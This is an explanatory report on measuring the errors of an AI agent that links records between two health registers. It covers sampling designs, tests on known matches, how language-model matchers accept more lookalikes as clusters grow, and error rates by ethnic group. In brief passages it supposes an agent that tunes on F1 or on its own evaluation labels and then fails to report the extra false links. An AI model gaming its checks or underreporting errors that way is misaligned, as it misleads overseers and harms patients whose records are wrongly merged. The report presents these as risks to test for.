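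On the Italian data, this method estimated that about 64% of FastLink's matches were false, close to the true 70%. But on a survey of older Americans, it estimated 63% when the true share was 49%, so its results are better treated as rough estimates. It also doesn't measure missed matches. In a health register, it would probably understate the false matches, because the software generates each invented person separately and so doesn't create twins for real patients at the same address.

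The matcher's scores are still useful for choosing which pairs to check. A paper in the *Proceedings of Statistics Canada Symposium 2016* suggests sampling links separately by the matching stage or blocking step that produced them, which shows where the errors arise. Lam and colleagues sample pairs from every score band and add extra pairs from records that have several plausible matches.

Their trial also shows that a complicated sampling design can give a poor overall estimate. With 34,263 of the 478,307 candidate pairs reviewed, the estimated share of true matches was off by 9.3 percentage points. A plain random sample of that size would usually come within half a point. The error was almost the same in all five repeats, which suggests a bias in the method rather than chance. An agency that uses such a design should check the result against a small plain random sample.

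### Testing on people whose matches are known

Sometimes a trusted identifier reveals the true matches for part of the data. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) uses one to check a linkage between mothers' delivery records and their babies' birth records in English hospitals. The linkage relied on details such as the hospital, the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy. In 15 maternity units, a separate computer system stored each mother's NHS number with her baby's, which identified the right mother for 72,817 babies. The linkage had connected 72,520 of these babies to a mother, 71,884 correctly, so its precision was 99.1% and its recall 98.7%.

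This test measures both kinds of error, including matches lost in blocking, but only for the people it covers. In the 15 units, 0.4% of babies had no link, compared with about 2% in the full national data, so those hospitals probably kept better records than most. The same problem would arise if staff hid the NHS numbers in the two registers from the agent and then used them to check its links, because patients with a recorded number probably have fewer gaps in their other fields.

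A trusted identifier is especially good for testing blocking. *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records* (Gross and Mueller-Smith, 2022) used fingerprint-based identifiers for people in Texas court and prison files. Ten overlapping blocking rules cut about 2 trillion possible pairs to 17.6 million and lost 32,211 of the 668,620 true matches, or 4.8%. The best single rule would have lost 18%. The paper's matcher found 95% of the true matches among pairs that survived blocking and were not used to train it. Counting the matches lost in blocking lowers this to about 90%.

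Without such an identifier, a statistical model may help. *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage* (Dasylva and Goussanou, 2022) describes one that needs no manual review to estimate the matches lost in blocking. The model requires a register that covers everyone and files without duplicates. The two health registers would qualify only if each person had exactly one record in each.

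In that simplest case, where every record should have a partner, staff can also work out a minimum number of missed matches by counting links. If the agent makes 950,000 links, it has missed at least 50,000 matches. The count doesn't reveal the other 10,000 missed matches because it includes an equal number of false links.

Comparing linked with unlinked records shows what kinds of records the agent misses. In the mother-baby data, the length of the pregnancy was missing for about 80% of the unlinked babies but only 12% of the correctly linked ones. The comparison works only if everyone in at least one file should have a match in the other. It wouldn't work for a link to a death register, because most people without a link are still alive. The comparison also can't find false links. Harron and colleagues could study false links only because they knew the true mothers. They found that twins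 and other multiple births made up about 20% of the false matches but under 3% of the correct ones.

Some false matches produce impossible histories, such as a hospital admission after the patient's death, a man with a caesarean section, or one death record linked to two people. Software can search the linked data for these without using names or addresses. But most false matches don't produce impossible histories. For example, two living women's records can combine into a believable one. Some impossible histories also come from coding mistakes in correctly linked records. Harron and colleagues therefore recommend these checks mainly for finding where errors are more common.

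### Sampling people instead of pairs

Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems*, avoid searching trillions of pairs by sampling whole clusters. A reviewer starts with a randomly chosen record, finds every other record of the same person, and compares this true cluster with the system's. Finding all of a person's records labels every pair that includes one of them. For a person with 10 records in a database of 1,000,010, that gives 45 matching pairs and 10 million non-matching ones.

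For each sampled record, the reviewer counts the partners the agent gave it, the partners it should have, and the partners that appear on both lists. Adding up these counts over the sample gives the two error measures:

- precision = partners on both lists ÷ partners the agent gave
- recall = partners on both lists ÷ true partners

Suppose staff draw 1,000 records from one of the two registers and search the other for each record's match. On average, the agent will have linked 940 to the right partner and 10 to the wrong one, and left 50 unlinked. Estimated precision is 940/950, or 98.9%, and estimated recall is 940/1,000, or 94%, give or take about 1.5 points. The searches find 60 missed matches. Finding that many by checking random pairs would have taken about a billion pairs.

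These two calculations need no weights, because every record had the same chance of selection. Estimating the share of patients whose records are all in the right cluster does require weights, because a patient with ten records is ten times as likely to enter the sample as a patient with one. Staff should therefore give the patient with ten records a tenth of the weight. Otherwise the result would mostly describe people who go to hospital often.

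Small samples can still give inaccurate estimates. Binette and colleagues tested the method on an artificial file of 10,000 records, with a matcher whose true precision was 91% and recall 97%. The precision estimate was typically off by 4.7 points with 200 sampled clusters and by 2.4 points with 800. Some samples of 200 contained no missed matches, so the method estimated recall at 100% with no margin of error. Most people in that file had only one record and so contributed no true pairs. The health registers should give steadier results, since nearly everyone in them has a matching record.

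Matchers often score much better on existing test sets than they would on the full file. In a small experiment in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022), a matcher had a true precision of 52%, but estimates from test sets were always above 80% and usually close to 100%. The number of true matches grows in proportion to the number of people, while the number of pairs of records from different people grows with its square. A test set with few people therefore contains relatively few pairs that a matcher might wrongly link.

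This effect can be large, as in the two registers. When identity numbers are missing, pairs of strangers outnumber true matches by nearly 290 to 1 among pairs that agree on birth date and sex but not postcode. In a test set of 1,000 random people from the same registers, about 234 true matches and 67 pairs of strangers would agree in this way. An agent that accepted all such pairs would be right 78% of the time in the test but 0.3% in the full registers.

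The solution is to run the agent on the full registers and count every link from a sampled record, including links to people outside the sample. Earlier tests on PatentsView, a public database that groups US patents by inventor, had shown nearly perfect precision. Binette, York and colleagues corrected for the sampling and, from two hand-checked samples, estimated precision at 87% and 88% and recall at 95% and 96%.

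### How the errors change research results

Researchers can't tell from error rates how wrong their findings are. A false match usually weakens an association because it pairs one person's treatment with another person's outcome. Robach and colleagues built data with a true effect of 20, then estimated the effect from imperfect links. When about 39% of the links were false, the estimate was 12.2, almost exactly the value expected if false links contributed nothing. When about 75% were false, the estimate was 1.8.

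Missed matches make events look rarer if researchers treat a missing link as proof that the event did not happen. In the children's intensive care data described earlier, the usual threshold method undercounted infections by 12% to 14%. When Harron and colleagues simulated files in which infection records belonging to intensive care patients were five times as likely as others to contain errors, the linkage found only 364 of 1,000 infections.

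Undercounting can weaken associations too. If a treatment raises the share of people with some outcome by 4.5 percentage points, and the linkage finds 80% of the outcomes in each group, the apparent effect is 3.6 points. Gross and Mueller-Smith ran simulations with a true effect of this size and found that both kinds of error shrank the estimate.

Researchers who receive match weights with the linked data can test how much this matters by rerunning their analysis at other thresholds. Harron and colleagues did so with the mother-baby records, using their original threshold of 20, a strict threshold of 45, and a rule that required exact agreement on six details. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. "Delivery risks" are problems such as birth trauma or a prolapsed umbilical cord.

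| | True matches | Cut-off 20 | Cut-off 45 | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies linked | 72,817 | 72,520 | 65,020 | 35,324 |
| False links | 0 | 636 | 212 | 22 |
| Premature births | 7.65% | 7.64% | 7.31% | 7.43% |
| Odds ratio for the baby's survival, with delivery risks compared with without | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Odds ratio for delivery risks, Black mothers compared with White | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

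The share of premature births hardly changed. The relationship between delivery risks and survival became uncertain under the exact rule, because half the babies had dropped out of the data and deaths were already rare.

The last row is more worrying because the exact rule made almost no false links, yet it produced a false but statistically significant difference between Black and White mothers. Black mothers and mothers with delivery risks were both harder to link, and the rule seems to have missed women who belonged to both groups especially often. Black mothers made up 6.5% of those with delivery risks in the true data, but only 4.7% after exact matching.

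A researcher without the true matches would see 0.97, 0.89 and 0.80 and couldn't be sure which was right. But the steady change as the rule tightens would give them good reason to suspect missed matches. Reruns are less informative when every threshold misses the same people, for example because blocking dropped them.

### What the agent must not label

All these estimates depend on labels, and an agent that supplies its own labels will repeat its matching mistakes in them. If it treats Emma and Ella as two spellings of one name when it links their records, it will probably do the same when it checks the link. A second language model may make the same mistake, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the link is correct.

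Human labels can also depend on the system. The staff who checked PatentsView began with the system's clusters, removed patents that didn't belong and searched for missing ones. If they found no errors, they assumed the cluster was right. Binette, York and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their estimates slightly optimistic.

For the two registers, records staff should draw the samples themselves and hide the agent's scores and decisions from the reviewers who label them. The reviewers need to label accepted links and whole clusters that start from randomly chosen records, including records the agent left unlinked. Their search tool shouldn't use the agent's blocking keys, or it will miss the people who moved house, as the agent did. Staff should also keep the finished labels from the agent, because if it tunes its settings on them, it will look more accurate on that sample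 than it is on the rest of the registers.

Some pairs of records can't be labelled from the registers alone, for example when a twin's record has no identity number or first name. Staff would have to find the original paper record or ask the family, and count the pair as unresolved if neither is possible.

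## Testing whether a language model holds its threshold

The cut-offs in the specification work only if a score means the same thing every time. A match weight does, because it is a sum, so the same two records always give the same total. But an agent may instead ask a language model whether two records belong together. The model's answer can depend on the wording of the question, the order of the records and how many other records are in the prompt. If these change the answers, the error rates change too, even when the threshold stays the same.

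### How language models match records

The simplest method is to ask the model about one pair of records at a time. The prompt contains both records as text, and the model answers yes or no. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such matchers usually output a word rather than a score. With many models, software can get a score by reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, and accept pairs above 0.5. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so the user has to ask several times and count the answers.

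Judging pairs one at a time doesn't use the fact that a record usually has at most one match in the other register. *CaRL-EM* (Guo, Klein and Huang, 2026) combines pair questions with two other kinds. In one, the model sees a record with two candidates and picks the likelier match. In the other, it sees a list of candidates and selects the best one or none. A model asked about each of two twins separately might match both to the same record, but with a list it can select at most one.

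A model can also group a whole set of records at once. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with eight records that takes five requests this way and 13 when the model is asked about one pair at a time. In the paper's tests, accuracy dropped when a set had more than about nine records. Accuracy was higher when records of the same entity were next to each other.

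Language models are most useful when spelling is a poor guide to whether two names match. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) explains that conventional software treats names as different if one record abbreviates the name, writes it in another script or puts it in the wrong field. A language model can often match them.

Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, built a test from 755,540 pairs of records, mostly from sanctions lists and registers of politicians and companies. The best language model reached an F1 of 99.0%, against 91.3% for the rule-based matcher. One pair was two men named Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of banned persons. The rule-based matcher scored them at 0.98 out of 1, although their identity numbers and fathers' names differ. The test makes matchers look somewhat better than they are, because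 answering yes to every pair would already give an F1 of 87.0%.

Results are less impressive on some other tasks. Guo and colleagues gave their system ten similar candidates for each record, and it averaged 76.1% on a version of F1 that also counts correct "none" answers. Ditto, an older matcher that uses a much smaller language model and learns from labelled pairs in each dataset, averaged 85.6%. On a simple set of product listings, counting shared words did as well as a language model, with an F1 of 0.950 against 0.948, according to Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*

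None of these tests used health records, and there is little evidence on ordinary people's records. *Household Movement Detection in Mixed-Format Occupancy Data Using LLM-Based Entity Resolution* (Oguri, Talburt and Cakmak, 2026) used artificial names and addresses. Its language model only picked out the names, correctly in 97% of 6,000 records, and other software made the links. The method is still interesting for matching people who move house, because if two people who shared an old address both appear at a new one, each match is evidence for the other.

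### What happens when a cluster grows

Most tests use fixed pairs of records, but a register in use keeps receiving new ones. The agent compares each new record with an existing cluster, and the prompt often lists every record already in that cluster. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, tested whether the length of that list changes the agent's answer about whether the new record matches.

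The researchers used records of French companies that had won public contracts. Each record showed a company's name, city and postcode. The researchers knew the true matches from the official company number, which they hid from the models. They chose the 266 companies with at least 17 records. For each company, they set aside one true record and found two lookalikes, records of other companies with similar names.

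The model then had to say whether a new record, either the true record or a lookalike, belonged with a cluster of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 verified records. Each larger cluster contained all the records in the smaller ones. Because the new record stayed the same, any change in the answer had to come from the cluster. The table compares clusters of 1 and 16 records.

| Model | Lookalikes accepted | True records accepted | AUC |
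|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8% → 25.0% | 22.6% → 58.6% | 0.70 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1% → 37.6% | 22.2% → 86.1% | 0.70 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% → 36.8% | 18.4% → 87.6% | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% → 33.8% | 42.5% → 81.2% | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1% → 17.7% | 14.3% → 44.4% | 0.70 → 0.75 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4% → 24.1% | 2.6% → 62.4% | 0.70 → 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% → 24.5% | 11% → 71% | not available |
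| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% → 22.0% | 0% → 53% | not available |

The share of lookalikes accepted rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in the six open models, whose files anyone can download. Han and colleagues also tested two commercial models on 100 of the companies, and the share rose by 24.0 points in Claude Sonnet 5 and 22.0 points in Claude Haiku 5.5.

AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a model tells true records from lookalikes, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true record scores higher than a randomly chosen lookalike. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The open models became much more likely to answer yes, but their AUC rose by only 0.05 to 0.08, which means they got slightly better at telling companies apart.

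The operating point therefore moved although the threshold stayed at 0.5. To measure how much the models had gained, Han and colleagues raised the threshold for 16-record clusters until the models accepted no more lookalikes than they had with one record. For Qwen2.5-32B, the share of true records accepted fell from 87.6% to 10.7%, below the 18.0% it accepted with a single record. Only Qwen3-32B clearly did better with the larger cluster, accepting 51.6% of true records against 42.5% with one.

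Suppose 1,000 true records and 1,000 lookalikes arrive at a register that uses Qwen2.5-32B. The model accepts 184 true records and 45 lookalikes if every cluster holds one record, and 876 true records and 368 lookalikes if every cluster holds 16. The larger clusters add 692 true matches and 323 false ones, which reduces total harm only if a false match is less than about 2.1 times as bad as a missed one. Under the specification, a false match is 10 times as bad, so total harm triples from 1,266 to 3,804.

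Prompt length doesn't explain the change. When Han and colleagues listed the same record 16 times, five of the six open models accepted fewer lookalikes than before. Listing the 16 different records in reverse order changed the rate by less than one point.

The more likely explanation is that each added record gives a stranger's record more details to match. Suppose a patient's cluster contains three addresses, two spellings of her surname and a nickname. A stranger may share the nickname with one record and the street with another, even if the stranger's own record doesn't look much like any single record in the cluster. Three of the open models accepted lookalikes that they would have rejected when comparing them with each member separately. Mistral-24B accepted 24.1% of lookalikes when it saw the whole cluster, but only 7.3% resembled any one member closely enough for the model to accept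 them.

### One false merge makes the next likelier

Han and colleagues also tested whether one wrong match makes a model more likely to accept another. They replaced one of four verified records in a cluster with a record from a lookalike company, then asked about a second record from that same company. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 30.8% of these second records when the cluster was clean and 55.1% when it contained the wrong record. The acceptance rate rose in all six open models, and it also rose when the test used clusters of 16 records.

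The evidence for the Claude models is weaker but points the same way. The rate rose from 7.5% to 14.2% for Haiku 5.5, and from 13.2% to 24.5% for Sonnet 5 with reasoning on. Without reasoning, Sonnet 5's increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

This is partly a sensible response to bad information. The prompt described every record in the cluster as verified, and the second record did belong with one of them. But it means false matches accumulate. If one of Ella's records enters Emma's cluster, Ella's later records are more likely to follow, and each one makes the cluster look more like a single person with two first names.

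### Errors made with high confidence

A model can be confident even when it is wrong. Qwen2.5-32B gave a match probability above 0.99 to 0.9% of lookalikes when the cluster held one record, and to 31.6% when it held 16. Qwen2.5-14B was similarly overconfident with full clusters. The other four open models were no more confident with the whole cluster than with its most similar member.

Han and colleagues also ran a linking test in which records arrived one by one. In clusters of eight or more, Qwen2.5-32B assigned a probability of at least 0.9999 to 90% of its decisions, including 83% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who saw only low-confidence pairs would miss most of these errors.

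Confidence can also be unreliable for missed matches. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) had two language models match 2,000 payment descriptions to lists of about 20 merchants, and kept an answer only when both models agreed. Five of the 938 merchants that both models selected were wrong, as were 46 of the 695 cases in which both reported no match. Those 46 errors remained even without a confidence threshold.

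A single strict threshold for accepting a merchant made this worse. It turned uncertain selections into "no match", which added 40 wrong "no match" answers. An agent should therefore record "not sure" separately from "different people".

Not every language model is so overconfident. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) studied RoBERTa, a small, older model they had trained for matching, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points on average, and a simple correction reduced the gap by up to 24%. However, they tested the model only on pairs of records, not on growing clusters.

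Asking a model to explain its answer is a poor way to check it. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from three models on ten datasets and found that they were often unstable and didn't reliably reflect what had driven the decision. A plausible reason for joining Emma and Ella is therefore little evidence that they should be joined.

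### Which remedies worked

A sceptical prompt had mixed results as a remedy. When Han and colleagues told the models to look for evidence of a different company before answering, Qwen2.5-14B improved, but Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2-32B accepted more lookalikes than before.

Showing only the last four records didn't help much either. Qwen2.5-32B still accepted 29.9% of lookalikes, compared with 36.8% when the prompt included all 16 records and 4.5% when it included one.

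They also audited each cluster when it reached 4, 8 or 16 records. The model compared each member with the first one again and removed any that it now rejected. This raised the number of model calls from 2.37 to 3.00 per record and left F1 unchanged.

A threshold set on labelled data did help. The researchers tested this on 2,572 records in 80 groups of easily confused companies. In the baseline, they showed the models only the first record of each cluster. They then showed them the whole cluster and used some of the groups to choose the threshold that found the most matches without lowering precision below the baseline. On the remaining groups, five of the six models found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as in the baseline, with no detectable loss of precision. Using a separate threshold for each cluster size did not improve the results further.

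This is good evidence for setting thresholds on labelled data, but weaker evidence that the result would be safe for patients. The test was too small to rule out a real loss of precision, possibly as large as 10 points for one model. The baseline's precision was only 70% to 89%, partly because the researchers picked companies that were hard to tell apart. The sample specification allows 0.5% false links, and nobody has shown that a threshold on these models' scores can meet that limit.

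A single threshold also controls only the overall rate of false matches. Even if that rate is acceptable, patients with many records could face more false matches than patients with few. When nearly all scores round to 1, no threshold can separate them, so the software has to keep the unrounded log-odds.

Common quality measures such as F1 can hide the problem. At the default threshold, showing Qwen2.5-14B whole clusters cut its precision from 0.74 to 0.61 but improved its F1, because it found many more matches. An agent that tuned itself on F1 would choose whole clusters and probably not report the extra false links.

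### Where the effect disappears

The test used only companies with at least 17 records, which are unusual, since about 88% of the French companies had only one. People differ from companies in ways that are useful for matching, since they have birth dates and don't have branches in other cities.

The effect also disappeared when one record was enough to identify the company. Han and colleagues repeated the test on 102 Czech and Bulgarian companies whose records included a full address. With a single record in the cluster, the models accepted 77% to 99% of true records, and none accepted significantly more lookalikes as clusters grew. Adding street addresses to the French records didn't remove the effect, so full addresses alone don't explain why it disappeared here.

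In the two health registers, pairs with an NHS number on both sides may behave like the Czech and Bulgarian companies. Pairs without one are probably closer to the French case. But a clear identity doesn't prevent further errors in a cluster that already contains one. Among the Czech and Bulgarian companies, one false merge raised Qwen2.5-32B's acceptance of the next record from the wrongly merged company from 2.4% to 67.5%.

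The effect also depends on how the agent asks. It appeared when the models answered pair questions in batches and when they selected a match from a list. When they had to group records, they made the opposite error. They left the new record out more often as the set grew, so they accepted fewer lookalikes but missed more true matches. An agency that switched to grouping to save money could replace a false-match problem with a missed-match problem.

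### Repeating and rewording the question

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Shrestha asked GPT-4o-mini five times about each of 200 pairs of products, with a setting that allows some randomness. On average the answers agreed 99.7% of the time, and 99% of the pairs got the same answer in all five runs. At that rate, an agent checking 100,000 pairs would get answers that depended on the run for about 1,000 of them. The products in the test were easy to match, so answers may vary more on harder pairs.

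Turning off a model's randomness doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites studies in which models' outputs varied even on hosted services that users expected to be deterministic.

Stable answers can still depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose genes from experimental data. Each model was consistent when given the same prompt again, but small changes in wording often led it to choose very different genes. In the company test, one reworded instruction made OLMo-2-32B and Mistral-24B reject almost everything, including more than 99% of the true records.

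A new prompt can change the balance between false matches and missed matches even when it improves the overall score. Smith and colleagues used software to optimise the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Precision rose from 89.8% to 98.0%, and F1 improved by about two points. But recall fell from 98.7% to 94.0%, which means the share of true matches missed rose from 1.3% to 6.0%. Someone should decide whether that change is an improvement when the records are for a sanctions list or a register of allergies.

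Shrestha's attempt to improve a prompt shows how a small test can mislead. He revised the prompt so that the model would give more weight to product codes, then tried it on 67 pairs the model had got wrong and 50 others as a control. The new prompt corrected 28 of the errors and introduced only one among the controls. On all 2,194 pairs, however, recall fell from 0.902 to 0.846.

In the small test, the change had already broken one pair in 50, or 2%. At that rate, it could be expected to break about 42 of the 2,086 pairs the model had originally gotten right, which would cancel most or all of the gain. The fixes looked far more valuable than they were because errors made up more than half of the small sample but only 5% of the full data.

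The order of candidates also affects accuracy, at least for some models. *LELA* (2026) reports tests on the related task of choosing which knowledge base entry a phrase refers to. Accuracy changed with the position of the right answer in the list, more so for smaller models. The position of the "none" option made no significant difference.

More reasoning does not reliably keep a model's threshold steady. Huang and colleagues found no clear gain from higher reasoning effort in five comparisons, although the models took 1.8 to 5 times as long. *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026) found that models asked to write out their reasoning missed more matches when records were sparse or ambiguous. With its default reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 still accepted many more lookalikes as clusters grew, from 4.5% to 25.0%.

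### When software treats the answers as near-certain

Some matching systems rely on language models more than this evidence supports. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Alper, a system that connects similar records in a network and queries a language model about the doubtful ones. Alper assumes by default that the model's confidence is 0.95. When the model selects a match, Alper links the new record to every record in the chosen cluster and gives each link a weight of 1.0, while links based on similarity alone get at most 0.8.

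This is a form of chaining. It saves money, and Alper scored higher than the other language-model systems on all eight test datasets. But one wrong answer about a cluster of 16 records creates 16 false links, all with the highest weight.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the language model's wrong answers reduced clustering quality by replacing its answers with correct ones. A score that combines the purity and completeness of clusters rose from 86.3 to 93.1 on a set of citations and from 79.6 to 83.2 on a set of camera listings. They also warn that too high a weight makes the network brittle when the model is wrong, though varying the weight between 0.5 and 2.0 changed the scores by less than two points.

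They also checked the 0.95 by estimating the model's confidence from 100 questions per dataset, which made almost no difference to the score. This supports 0.95 as an average, but doesn't show that the model is equally reliable for small and large clusters.

Alper avoids long lists by showing the model only the most similar record from each cluster. But a large cluster is more likely to contain a record that resembles one from a different entity. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B about each cluster member separately and accepted a new record if the model matched it to any of them. The share of similar records from other entities that were accepted still rose from 4.5% with one member to 23.1% with 16.

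### A test to run before the agent starts

If the agency wants a language model to decide whether any pairs in the two registers match, staff should first test it on records whose true matches they know. They could use 500 true matches and 500 lookalikes, including twins, parents and children with the same name, and strangers who share a name and birth date. Some records should lack an NHS number, and staff should report the results for those separately. Staff then change one thing at a time in the test.

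| What changes | How to test it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Show 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 records of the same person, with each larger cluster containing the smaller ones | The model accepts more lookalikes as the cluster grows |
| Wording | At every cluster size, use the approved prompt and two others with the same meaning | Either error rate depends on the prompt |
| Order | Reverse the 16 records; if the agent selects from a list of ten, put the right answer in each position | The answer depends on position |
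| Repetition | Send every request with the approved prompt five times, spread over several days | Some pairs get both answers |
| An earlier mistake | Replace one of four records with a lookalike's, then ask about the lookalike's second record | The model accepts more of these second records |

Few patients will have 16 records, so staff can stop testing at the largest cluster size they expect. They should still include clusters of four, because most of the effect had already appeared at that size in the French data.

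The whole test takes about 42,000 questions. At the price Pavani and colleagues gave for labelling pairs, it would cost about $19. Longer prompts cost more, but even at ten times the price the test would cost under $200. Finding the labelled records will take far more effort than running the test.

Staff should compare the answers for each pair across settings, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a total. If cluster size made no difference, changes from no to yes would be about as common as changes from yes to no, and ten changes would all go from no to yes only about once in 1,000 tests. In the French data, 173 of Qwen2.5-32B's answers about lookalikes changed from no to yes when the cluster grew from 1 record to 16, and one changed from yes to no.

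The head of records should set the acceptable error rates before seeing any results. Staff can then choose the threshold using half of the people in the test and check it on the other half, at every cluster size. If error rates are still too high for large clusters, the agent can compare the new record with individual records in the cluster under a written rule, such as requiring two of them to match. This would probably miss more true matches, but a reviewer could see which records supported each link.

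Staff need to repeat the test after every model update and after any change to the prompt, the fields shown or the reasoning setting. Checking single pairs isn't enough, because models that perform alike on pairs can differ on larger clusters. With one record in the cluster, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 6.8% of lookalikes and Qwen2.5-14B accepted 7.1%, and both accepted about 22% of true records. With 16 records, the 7B model accepted 25.0% of lookalikes and the 14B model accepted 37.6%.

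A new model needs its own threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, with one record in the cluster, Mistral-24B accepted 2.6% of true records and Qwen3-32B accepted 42.5%. The agent should keep using the old version until the new one has passed testing with its own threshold. If the provider withdraws the old version first, the affected pairs should go to a reviewer or stay unlinked.

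## Auditing errors by population group

An agent can meet the overall limits in its specification and still fail one group of patients. Of the 60,000 true matches it missed in the two registers, 4,000 could belong to a group of 20,000 people. The agent would then have missed 20% of that group's matches, compared with 5.7% of everyone else's. The overall figure would not show this difference, so staff have to measure both kinds of error for each group.

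### Why some people's records are harder to link

Missed matches occur mainly because personal details change or are missing. Many women change their surname when they marry, and young adults move often. Randall, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error*, add that a newborn's first record may have no first name and may carry the mother's surname.

Identity numbers are also missing more often for some groups. In English hospital records from 1998 to 2003, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found that the NHS number was missing from 38% of records for White patients, 55% for Black patients and 62% for patients in a combined "Chinese/Other" group. It was missing from 81% of records for patients with an address outside England.

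Names are hard to compare by spelling. A common similarity measure scores "Robert" and "Roberta" at 0.97 out of 1, but "Robert" and "Bob" at only 0.50, according to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*. Transliteration, or writing a name in another alphabet, adds more variants. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) describes how inconsistent transliteration, varied naming customs and typing errors make it hard to match people in Indian identity data.

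Blocking can miss these people's matches before the agent calculates any score. Randall and colleagues compared two records only if they shared a full birth date, or a first initial and a Soundex code for the surname. Soundex keeps the first letter of a name and encodes the remaining consonants by sound. The same Chinese surname is usually written Huang in Mandarin and Wong in Cantonese, which gives the codes H520 and W520. If a person's two records use different spellings and one has a mistyped birth date, an agent following these rules never compares them.

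False matches are more likely when many people share a name. Randall and colleagues point out that a very large proportion of Vietnamese women have the middle name Thi, so agreement on it is weak evidence that two records belong to the same person. False matches are also a risk with short names. For example, a rule that lets surnames differ by two characters would accept Li and Wu as the same name.

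Some safeguards against false matches cause missed matches for particular groups. The old English hospital rule would not link patients on birth date, sex and postcode alone if the postcode belonged to a communal address. This avoided linking strangers in the same hostel, but it could also leave one resident's records unlinked. *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage* (Jewell, Broadbent and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar rule that excludes people whose recorded birth date is 1 January. That date often stands in for an unknown birthday, so people who don't know theirs depend entirely on having an NHS number to be linked.

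### What hospital records show

The clearest evidence on both kinds of error comes from children's intensive care. In *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) applied the old hospital rule to 166,406 admissions in England, Scotland and Wales. They compared its links with patient identities that a national audit had assigned separately. The audit had used names as well as the other details, and its staff had checked doubtful pairs by hand.

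The rule made 176 false matches (0.2%) and missed 3,609 true ones (4.1%). It classed 51.2% of the records as belonging to readmitted patients, when the true figure was 53.2%, so it undercounted readmissions by 3.8%. The table compares each ethnic group's odds of an error with those of White children, after adjusting for age, sex, deprivation, hospital and type of admission. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

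| Ethnic group | Odds of a false match | Odds of a missed match |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1.56 (0.75 to 3.25) | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.48) |
| Asian | 3.16 (1.51 to 6.62) | 1.35 (1.03 to 1.77) |
| Black | 4.12 (1.81 to 9.38) | 3.59 (2.84 to 4.53) |
| Other | 3.23 (1.93 to 5.39) | 2.38 (2.07 to 2.73) |

Black children had higher rates of both missed and false matches than White children. A rule that was only too strict for Black children would have caused more missed matches but fewer false ones, so this pattern suggests that their records contained less identifying information. Changing the threshold can't fix that. The false-match rates are uncertain, though, because only 11 Black children and 34 White children had a false match.

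In a 2017 study of English hospital admissions, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues tested whether adding match weights to the old rule would help. The table shows the percentage of true matches missed before and after.

| Patients | 1998–2003, old rule | 1998–2003, with weights | 2010–2015, old rule | 2010–2015, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Asian | 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
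| Black | 7.0 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chinese/Other | 11.7 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ethnic group not recorded | 10.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Address outside England | 69.4 | not given | 31.6 | 0.8 |

The weights helped every group, and those with the most missed matches gained the most. Better data helped about as much. Under the old rule, the gap in missed-match rates between White and Chinese/Other patients shrank from 4.9 percentage points to 0.6 as more records included an NHS number. But the Chinese/Other rate rose from 1.7 times the White rate to about three times. An audit should report both the difference and the ratio, because either one alone can mislead.

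This study reports false matches by period but not by group, so it can't show whether the improvement came with more false matches for some groups. It also used ethnic group, among other details, to decide which records in its reference data belonged to the same patient. If staff recorded a patient as Mixed at one admission and Black at the next, the study was less likely to count those records as a true match, so it may have understated the errors for such patients.

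Missed matches also distorted comparisons between groups. The old rule counted 1,031 homeless patients, while the reference data had 782. It gave an odds ratio of 0.40 for their readmission within a year, compared with patients from less deprived areas, instead of 0.58. Adding the weights brought the count to 787 and the odds ratio to 0.60.

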